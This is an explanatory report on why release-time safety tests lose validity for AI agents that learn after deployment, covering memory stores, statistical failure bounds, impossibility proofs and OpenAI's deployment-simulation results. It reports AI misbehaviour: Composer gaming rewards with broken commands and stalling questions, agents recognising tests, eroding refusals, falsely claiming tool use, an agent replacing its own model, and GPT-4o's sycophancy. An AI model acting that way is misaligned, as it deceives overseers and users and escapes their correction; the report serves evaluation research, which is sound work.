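# Evaluating AI agents whose behaviour keeps changing after deployment

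## What can change in an AI agent after release?

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as answering mail or writing and running code. Developers test agents before release, and customers and regulators tend to assume the results describe the product in use. That is reasonable if the agent stays the same, but many agents change after release. They keep notes on their users and write instructions for their own later use, and at least one company retrains its agent's model several times a day. People and other programs also change how they behave in response. How long a test result stays accurate depends on what has changed.

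### The model and its surroundings

An AI agent is built around a model, now nearly always a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of an artificial neural network influences another. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful, and after that they normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the AI news site Transformer in early 2026, explains that a user who praises a chatbot's answer changes none of its weights.

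A model works on the contents of its context window, the text that it can process at one time. Chat software appends each question and answer to that text, so the tenth reply can refer to the first. Each exchange is called a turn, and the turns that share a context window form a session. A new session starts with only the text that the surrounding software puts into the window.

The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. It supplies the system prompt (the opening instructions of each session), runs the searches and commands that the model requests, and saves files. Developers may fit the model and harness closely together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model inside a simulated harness that matched its own product. A test of a model in one harness is therefore only a partial guide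 to how an agent will behave when it runs the same model in another.

An evaluation tests how an AI system behaves under set conditions. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish two kinds of trait that evaluations try to measure. A capability is something a system can do, such as plan a long project or help with a chemical synthesis. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as refuse a dangerous request. The two can change independently. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox can send mail from its first day, but whether it asks before sending is a propensity. One common measure of propensity is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests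 that an agent carries out.

Some things that shape an agent's behaviour fit neither heading. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate out the particular facts a system holds, such as a customer's billing record, and the tools and permissions it has. If a user connects an assistant to a bank account, the assistant's abilities and habits stay the same, but its mistakes can now cost money.

Most evaluations before release are snapshot evaluations. They test a system as it stands at one moment, with its learning switched off or ignored.

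### Three sources of change

The agent itself may keep learning after release, through its context window, stored memory or changes to its weights. This is called continual learning. An agent that rewrites its own memory, instructions, skills or weights in response to experience is called a self-evolving agent.

Users and other agents may adapt even if the agent itself learns nothing. People find wordings that get past a refusal and share them. Programs that interact with the agent adjust to its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that a system's outputs help determine its next inputs, either because the environment reacts to them or because the system chooses the next input itself, for example by calling a tool. The inputs are then non-stationary, meaning that their probabilities change over time. In a population, which is a set of agents that interact and may learn from one another,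 each agent is part of the others' changing environment.

Finally, the tasks or the facts of the world may change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, the German engineering company, where the data covered 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in operation, so the models had to learn the new without losing the old. Keeping all the sensor data and retraining from scratch was often impractical, because the machines generate too much of it. Methods built for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. Holding a model still is no protection against this kind of change. The weights stay as they were while the work moves away from them.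 (Statisticians call a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs concept drift.)

These changes differ from a developer's release of a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual release cycle with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer trains it, freezes the weights, evaluates it and puts it into service. Months later, the developer collects feedback, trains a second version and evaluates that one before it replaces the first. Each release has a date and a name, someone decides to make it, and evaluators have a fixed system to test. When CodeBot instead updates its weights each time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, no release marks the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly exclude new versions and one-off retraining by a customer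 from their account of continual learning, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

### Levels of learning, and a notation for them

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning by the thing that changes.

*Within a session*, information builds up in the context window and affects later replies. That information is lost when the session ends, but a session can be long. With Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent, a chat over a messaging service can run for weeks as a single session, according to *Persistent Memory* by its maker, Nous Research.

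An agent can change *through a store* while the model's weights stay the same. The system writes information outside the model and retrieves it in later turns or sessions. The store may hold notes about a user, a searchable collection of documents, or skills, which are saved instructions for a type of task. Text or data that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones is called persistent memory.

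An agent can change *through its weights* when its parameters change after release in response to what it encounters. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include methods that alter an agent's architecture in this category.

A single agent can combine these kinds of change, which also differ in whom they affect. Learning within a session naturally involves one user, whereas a store or a set of weights can be separate for each user or shared by all. With separate stores, a single release becomes a slightly different system for each user.

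The notation is short. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state includes whatever the system carries forward from the past: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights, settings. After each turn an update rule revises it, using the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. When an input $x$ arrives, the system draws its output from the probability distribution

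$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

which gives the chance of every possible output, given the state and the input. The same question can therefore meet different odds in March and in June.

A frozen system is the special case in which the state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every session and turn, and the output probabilities depend only on $x$. Such a system may still word its answer to the same question differently on two occasions, because it samples its output at random. But the probability of each answer is the same for every user on every day, so a tester who asks often enough can estimate the probabilities that users will meet.

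Seen this way, the sources of change are distinct. Learning alters $z$, while adaptation by others alters which $x$ arrive. A change in the world may also alter the mix of inputs, or it may change which output is correct while leaving the input and output the same. An auditor who confirms that every weight and file is unchanged since release day has ruled out only learning.

A system's full state is too large and too specific to that system to test in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it as a profile of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe a person by traits. The system's trajectory is the path this profile takes over turns and sessions, and they want evaluators to test that path as well as its starting point. Two copies of the same release will follow different trajectories if they meet different users. A lasting change in how a system responds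 to the same kind of input is called behavioural drift.

### One note, two sessions

A hypothetical assistant manages mail and a calendar for a user called Ana. Its memory works like that of Nous Research's Hermes Agent, which has two text files, one for working notes (up to 2,200 characters) and one for a profile of the user (up to 1,375). The harness copies both into the system prompt when a session starts.

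On Monday Ana asks the assistant to accept a colleague's invitation to lunch. It drafts a two-line reply and asks whether to send it. She says it does not need to check with her about short replies, and the assistant adds an entry to her profile: "User wants short replies sent without confirmation." It stops asking for the rest of the session because Ana's remark is still in the context window. The new entry is saved on disk but has no effect yet, because the harness read the profile at the start of the session and will not refresh the prompt until the next one. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes the same delay for a user who mentions her name halfway through a conversation.

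On Thursday Ana opens a new session. Monday's conversation is no longer in the context window, but the entry is now in the system prompt. She asks the assistant to deal with anything simple in her inbox. Her landlord has emailed to ask whether she will renew her lease at a higher rent, and the assistant could treat this as simple because "Yes, happy to renew" is a short reply. On release day it would very probably have shown her the draft first, but now it may send the reply without showing her.

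Here $x$ is Thursday's request together with the landlord's message. Suppose the assistant asks first 95 times in 100 under the release state $z_{0,0}$ and 20 times in 100 under Thursday's state (both figures are made up). The entry makes asking less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic describes the similar notes kept by its coding agent, Claude Code, as context and not as enforced configuration. No weight has changed, and neither has any capability, since the assistant could always send mail. Its propensity to ask first has changed, though nobody intended that. Ana was talking about lunch, but the entry recorded only what she said about length.

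Now suppose the assistant saves its way of clearing the inbox as a skill. Hermes Agent can create and revise skills, and Nous Research notes that it may offer to save an approach after solving a complex problem. The permission to send without asking is now in both Ana's profile and the skill, so deleting the profile entry doesn't remove it from the skill. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, warns that a deleted record can survive in something derived from it, and that an agent can reuse a skill learned from one success in situations where it no longer fits.

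Ana may not see every such change. By default, Hermes Agent saves entries without asking for approval, and a background review after a turn can add notes or revise skills. The agent normally posts a brief notice in the chat, and a user can require approval for each write. When a file is full, the agent has to shorten or remove old entries before adding another, so what it keeps from March depends partly on how much happened in April.

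The assistant's surroundings can change while its files stay the same. The landlord's software might learn that brief, friendly messages to Ana get an answer within seconds. Or the colleague from Monday might leave for a supplier whose hospitality Ana has to decline, and it would then be wrong to promptly accept their lunch invitation.

### What is in use in December 2026

Practically every chat assistant learns within a session, and learning through a store is now common. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) recounts that OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to more of a user's past chats in April 2025, and that Google released a tool in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. If a user imports months of stored material, Gemini starts the first turn in a state that none of its evaluators has seen.

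Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity all have memory, and reported that Claude's is on by default on every personal plan, including the free one. Coding agents have memory too. Claude Code, for example, writes notes from a programmer's corrections and loads them at the start of later conversations. Developers have good reason to add such features, since memory improved results by 39% on one of Anthropic's internal tests of agents, according to Rijo (2026) in *Agent memory*.

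Early in 2026, Transformer described the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, as frozen once in service. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, wrote that such models did not yet have continual learning, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought it was still some way off at scale. The apparent conflict between these statements and the spread of memory is mostly a matter of definition. Lawfare and the Oxford group reserve "continual learning" for changes to what the model itself encodes, while Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to context and stores. The Oxford group uses the narrower definition because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction matters for repair but is less important for testing, because Ana's assistant departed from its tested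 behaviour although its weights had not changed.

*Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, published in the newsletter Gradient Flow in the summer of 2026, counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. According to the article, memory and self-revised instructions were already arriving, but routine weight updates would have to wait until companies had better ways to handle privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback.

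Cursor is the main exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns billions of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) from users' sessions into reward signals, computes new weights for its Composer model, checks them against its own test suites and deploys them if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Whether this is continual learning or a very fast series of releases is debatable. As with a release, Cursor tests each checkpoint (a saved set of weights) before deploying it, and the checkpoint stays fixed while in use. But the changes come from use, and outside testers would struggle to keep up with them. In the week an evaluator might need to examine one checkpoint, Cursor could deploy more than thirty newer ones.

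## What does a test passed at release prove about later behaviour?

Anyone who relies on a release test months later is making an inference, usually without stating it. Written out, it runs as follows.

- *Test result:* the agent rarely failed when testers examined it at time 0.
- *Same system:* at time $t$ the agent responds to any given input as it did at time 0.
- *Same inputs:* the requests at time $t$ are of the same kinds as the test requests, in about the same proportions.
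- *Same surroundings:* the people and programs around the agent act as the test assumed.
- *Same conduct:* the agent behaves in use as it behaves in tests.
- *Conclusion:* the agent rarely fails at time $t$.

A formula shows where each premise enters. Write $z_t$ for the agent's internal state at time $t$, leaving out session numbers. Let $D_t(x)$ be the share of requests at that time that consist of input $x$. Let $f(z_t, x, e_t)$ be the chance that the agent's response to $x$ leads to a failure, given the people and programs $e_t$ around it. The failure rate is then

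$$r_t = \sum_x D_t(x)\, f(z_t, x, e_t).$$

A release test estimates this sum for the release state $z_0$, the testers' mix of requests and their stand-ins for users. The premises about system, inputs and surroundings are that $z$, $D$ and $e$ stay at their tested values. The premise about conduct is that $f$ is the same whether or not anyone is grading the response.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. One line in Ana's profile was enough to break the same-system premise for her mail assistant. If her landlord had started using software that treats every friendly reply as a signed renewal, the same replies from the assistant could have done more harm. The premise about conduct can fail too. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment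 from a real one, and behaves differently in each. Better simulation would help, but Jackson and colleagues found that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim that rests on evaluations. For an existing model, the assumptions they list concern the quality of the test, such as whether the testers thought of every way the model could cause harm, whether the test tasks were good proxies for the dangerous ones, and whether the testers drew out everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can currently justify many of these assumptions. Even if the test were faultless, a safety claim would still depend on the premises about time.

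### How a bound grows

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure. Its failure rate $r_0$ may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is $(1-r_0)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $r_0$ is about 0.1% and smaller when $r_0$ is higher. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

When an event never occurs in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about $3/n$, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent with a million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone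 who reads "no events" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked.

The limit also depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are really 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike. The testers then have only 100 independent results, and the limit rises to about 3%. Even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

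Now let the agent change. If update $i$ can add at most $\delta_i$ to the failure rate, then after $n$ updates

$$r_n \le r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i.$$

If each update can add at most 0.01 percentage points, 100 updates raise the limit from 0.1% to 1.1%. If each update were a new checkpoint of Cursor's Composer, at the model's top rate of one every five hours, that would take three weeks. The agent may be no worse by then, and could be better, but the limit that the release test guarantees is eleven times higher.

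Without a cap, a single update could change the failure rate by any amount, so the test puts no bound on the later failure rate. In the made-up figures for Ana's assistant, one saved sentence cut the chance of asking first from 95% to 20%, a change 7,500 times as large as the cap.

A developer could hardly establish the cap by testing. Showing that a new version fails less than 0.01% of the time takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a developer who had run them would no longer need the old result. Uncertainty about the caps also accumulates. If a developer is 95% sure of each one, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 caps hold is about 0.6%. A useful cap would have to come from the way the update works, for example from a restriction on what it can alter.

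Even a guaranteed cap on the change per update eventually stops being useful if it stays the same size. At 0.01 percentage points per update, the limit reaches 100% after 9,990 updates. If the cap instead halves with each update, the additions never total more than 0.02 points and the limit always stays below 0.12%, but the agent soon has almost no room to change.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this trade-off for a gate that accepts or rejects a system's proposed changes to itself. For the total risk to stay bounded, the chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite number, however many changes are proposed. If the gate is a classifier, which sorts changes by their features, and safe and unsafe changes look alike, it must reject many safe changes to meet this condition. Suppose the scores of safe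 and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the chances of wrongly accepting an unsafe change may total 1 over a million proposals. The gate would then accept only about 87 safe changes in a million. A gate that requires a proof of safety for each change is not subject to this limit. Scrivens tried one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it accepted about 35% of the safe changes, but its safety guarantee depended on estimated constants.

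Test evidence can still be useful after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has a clean record from autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The car stays the same and only its inputs change. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. The calculation requires grounds to believe that the new conditions are no worse. Weather records can provide them for a change of season, but it is less clear what could do so for an agent that has spent three months learning from strangers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues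 leave changes to the system itself for later work.

Aircraft certifiers build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights' worth of evidence, whereas the Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million flights. The tests alone could not justify confidence in an aircraft's whole lifetime of service. At first, the certifier needs confidence only in, say, six months of operation by a few aircraft. A clean record from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. This method suits a design that stays the same. When an agent changes every week, part of the record from each period comes from versions that are no longer in use.

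### Barez's expiry argument

In a January 2026 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. When a government institute tests a model, its report is useful because people then use the same model that was tested. If the model learns from its users, Barez says, the evaluation has a half-life, because they are soon using a different model from the one in the report.

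In tests before release, the article's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses to write malware, offers only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Barez describes three ways those findings could go out of date within six months.

Capability drift can make a release test's result out of date. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting flaws from these conversations, though nobody set out to teach it. The original finding that its capability was limited is then no longer true.

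CodeBot may also become less firm in its refusals, even if no one attacks it. Users sometimes push back when it declines a request, perhaps explaining that they test systems for a living, and many are telling the truth. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it complies with them more often.

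CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests. Formal questions, systematic probing and certain turns of phrase are more common in evaluations than in ordinary work, and CodeBot could learn to behave more cautiously when it encounters them. This case is the hardest for evaluators because repeating the test would reveal capability drift or eroded refusals but would not reveal this change. Barez notes that constant testing also creates a problem, because a system that learns from every interaction learns from the tests too.

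Barez gives a reason to take the first two possibilities seriously. A model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and nothing prevents later learning from overwriting it.

The scenarios are hypothetical, and Barez gives no measurements. Cursor's experience offers some support for the idea that live learning produces unwanted habits. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had sent a tool an invalid command. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and its rate of editing fell steeply.

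But Cursor's staff spotted the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, so developers can notice this kind of drift. Asking more questions before risky edits is, if anything, a cautious habit, so an out-of-date test can make an agent look either more or less cautious than it now is. "Half-life" also suggests a steady, known rate of decay, which nobody has established for agents. Barez would like reports to have expiry dates and models to have limits on how far they may drift before someone must test them again, but both are hard to set without a known rate.

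### Are frozen weights enough?

Barez concedes that the weights of frontier models are still mostly frozen after deployment. This is a fair reason to consider Barez's three scenarios remote, since each depends on changes to the weights, but it is a much weaker defence of release tests in general.

Even if an agent's weights stay fixed, changes to its memory can mean that it is no longer the same system that was tested. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that analysts should examine the stored content, the final behaviour, and how a change in stored state alters what the agent may do with it. Ana's profile entry was harmless as text, but it became dangerous when the assistant treated it as permission to answer a landlord.

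Some weights are changing as well. Composer 1.5 learned from live use, and in Cursor's comparison tests users kept slightly more of its edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. For Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor can release a new version and gather enough user responses for another round of training within two hours. These products are specialised but near the frontier in their field. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. Agents may even change weights without being told to. In experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on during routine software maintenance.

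### What the impossibility proofs assume

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, and an adversarial prompt is one worded to get past them. The proof concerns fixed guardrails facing new inputs, so it applies even to a system that does not learn after release.

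*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that a finite set of consistent rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unproved. The argument uses statements of the form "no program of length $n$ or less outputs this prompt". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless opening about the weather. There are only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify the statement for one of them, a short program could run the checker through every possible proof until it found such a prompt, and then output it. For large $n$, that program is shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement, so no checker can verify it. A second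 version of the theorem covers real models, whose context windows are finite but hold far too many prompts for anyone to test them all.

This result is narrower than NIST's announcement suggests. It can only apply to a system that still answers useful requests, because nobody can evade a filter that blocks everything. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, not harm. Vassilev uses a less formal argument to conclude that a harmful prompt can get through, which is that human language offers endless ways to disguise a request. That argument is persuasive on its own, and Vassilev cites experiments in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

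NIST's practical advice is sensible even without the theorem. NIST recommends that red teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that operators be ready to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. But each guardrail update also changes the system, which again puts in doubt the premise that the system in use is the same one that passed the release test.

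*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that change over time. If the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, testers could check every input from 0 to $t$ on day $t$. It is easy to define a system that, each day, responds safely to exactly those inputs and unsafely to all the rest. On day 10 it passes all its tests but would fail on input 11. On day 11 the testers add input 11, but the system now handles it safely and fails from input 12 onward. The system therefore passes every test each day while remaining unsafe on all untested inputs. Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to any tester who uses a fixed, computable rule to pick a finite set of inputs each day and who approves the system whenever all the responses are safe.

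The construction needs an unlimited supply of inputs and a system built around the testers' rule. It also counts a system as unsafe if it would respond badly to even one input. Testers who drew their inputs at random from real use would soon catch this system, unless users rarely entered inputs outside the tested set. Random sampling would also let them put an upper limit on the failure rate, as in the example of 3,000 tests, but they couldn't show that the rate was zero.

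Gumbau Mezquita also proves in the same paper that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the modifications can turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and notes that the result may not apply if a developer permits only a small, fixed set of changes. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certification. This goes further than the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every system. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular update to a particular system is safe, as Scrivens's proof-based gate is meant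 to do.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that statistics alone cannot bound the later failures of a system that behaves normally only until it is certified.

These proofs establish that a bad case exists, usually one that somebody designed to defeat the test. They don't show that ordinary drift is large. Gumbau Mezquita writes that a system that always fails just beyond the tests is unlikely to arise by accident, and that whether a real one behaves like that is an empirical question. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever crash, yet engineers verify particular programs and airliners rely on software every day.

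There is no particular reason to expect ordinary learning to produce errors where testers aren't looking. An agent that learns from its own test results is an exception, because its learning favours whatever passes the tests. For other agents, the theorems do not establish how fast the failure rate changes. It could move by a thousandth of a percentage point in a year or double in a week. Only measurements can show how fast it changes, and researchers have begun to make them for agents that build up memory and skills.

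## How well have release tests predicted what happened in use?

Release tests have a mixed record even for models that do not learn by themselves, and that record is the baseline for judging systems that do. If an agent behaves worse in June than its March test suggested, it may have learned bad habits, or the test may have been a poor predictor from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world behaviour, and warns that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict that behaviour. OpenAI has measured the gap for several of its own models.

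### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026 for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in public use. The researchers take de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. If 30 replies in 100,000 contain hateful content, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the new model is released, the grading model checks a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

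OpenAI also tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of past conversations in which its models misbehaved. These tests show whether a new model handles hard cases better. But hard cases are a small part of ordinary use, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the failure rate users will encounter.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although the model was already in use.

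### Direction and size

In the best-known result, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Each case is one type of forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16. A developer does not know before release which changes will be large, so 74% is arguably the better guide to how reliable such a forecast is.

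A prediction can also get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, an increase of about 18 times, while the simulated rate rose only from 0.7 to 1.3. This counts as a correct prediction because the direction was right, but a safety team relying on it would have prepared for only about a doubling.

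To measure errors in size, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied:

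| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the last two rows, OpenAI would have predicted better by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Across all 20 categories, the simulation came closer than that assumption in only 11, and on average it was no better, by a scoring rule that the researchers had chosen in advance. The old rates were hard to improve on because they changed little in many categories. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer in 8.

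The method provides little information about rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time, which is above chance but a weak basis for approving a release.

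### Different inputs

A forecast can be wrong because users send different requests to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the inputs matched real use, so any remaining error came from the simulation. They also isolated the effect of the inputs by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

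The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. The inputs had only a small effect, which is reassuring for one ordinary upgrade, but they caution that this is no evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use for different things. The study also simulated only one reply at a time, so it could not capture how users adapt to a model over a conversation.

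Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in service. In the typical category, they varied more during that time than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. A rise in failures over a few weeks is weak evidence that a learning agent has learned harmful behaviour if models that learn nothing show similar rises.

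Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Running 100 of these takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But tools that would change anything return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover persistent state or side effects. A test like this might show what Ana's assistant would write to her landlord, but not how a note from Monday would affect its session on Thursday.

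For its internal coding agents, OpenAI had a model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of that conversation and records of past tool responses. Another model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. When the simulating model had all this material, the second model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

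### A different version under the same name

A product can also change because its developer replaces the model. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers could change only the model.

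GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime number task rose from 50% to 76%, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the paper showed a change in the models' behaviour but no loss of capability, although many readers had taken it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The paper's maths questions had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added composites, they found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", and that neither usually checked by dividing. They also pointed out that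 the programming test failed any answer with extra text around the code and never checked whether the code was correct.

The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. They support part of the criticism, because the June model recognised about 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites, so its score depended almost entirely on the mix of questions. But the March model was right about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, which is better than always guessing "prime". The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor that makes them easy to identify.

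Developers who had built products on the March version of GPT-4 could no longer count on the same prompt producing the same kind of answer. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4 might have become worse at some tasks while most metrics improved.

A more serious case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

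The release tests generally looked good, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The trial's evidence was current, since it used the actual model and real requests, but it measured whether people liked the replies, and people can like flattery.

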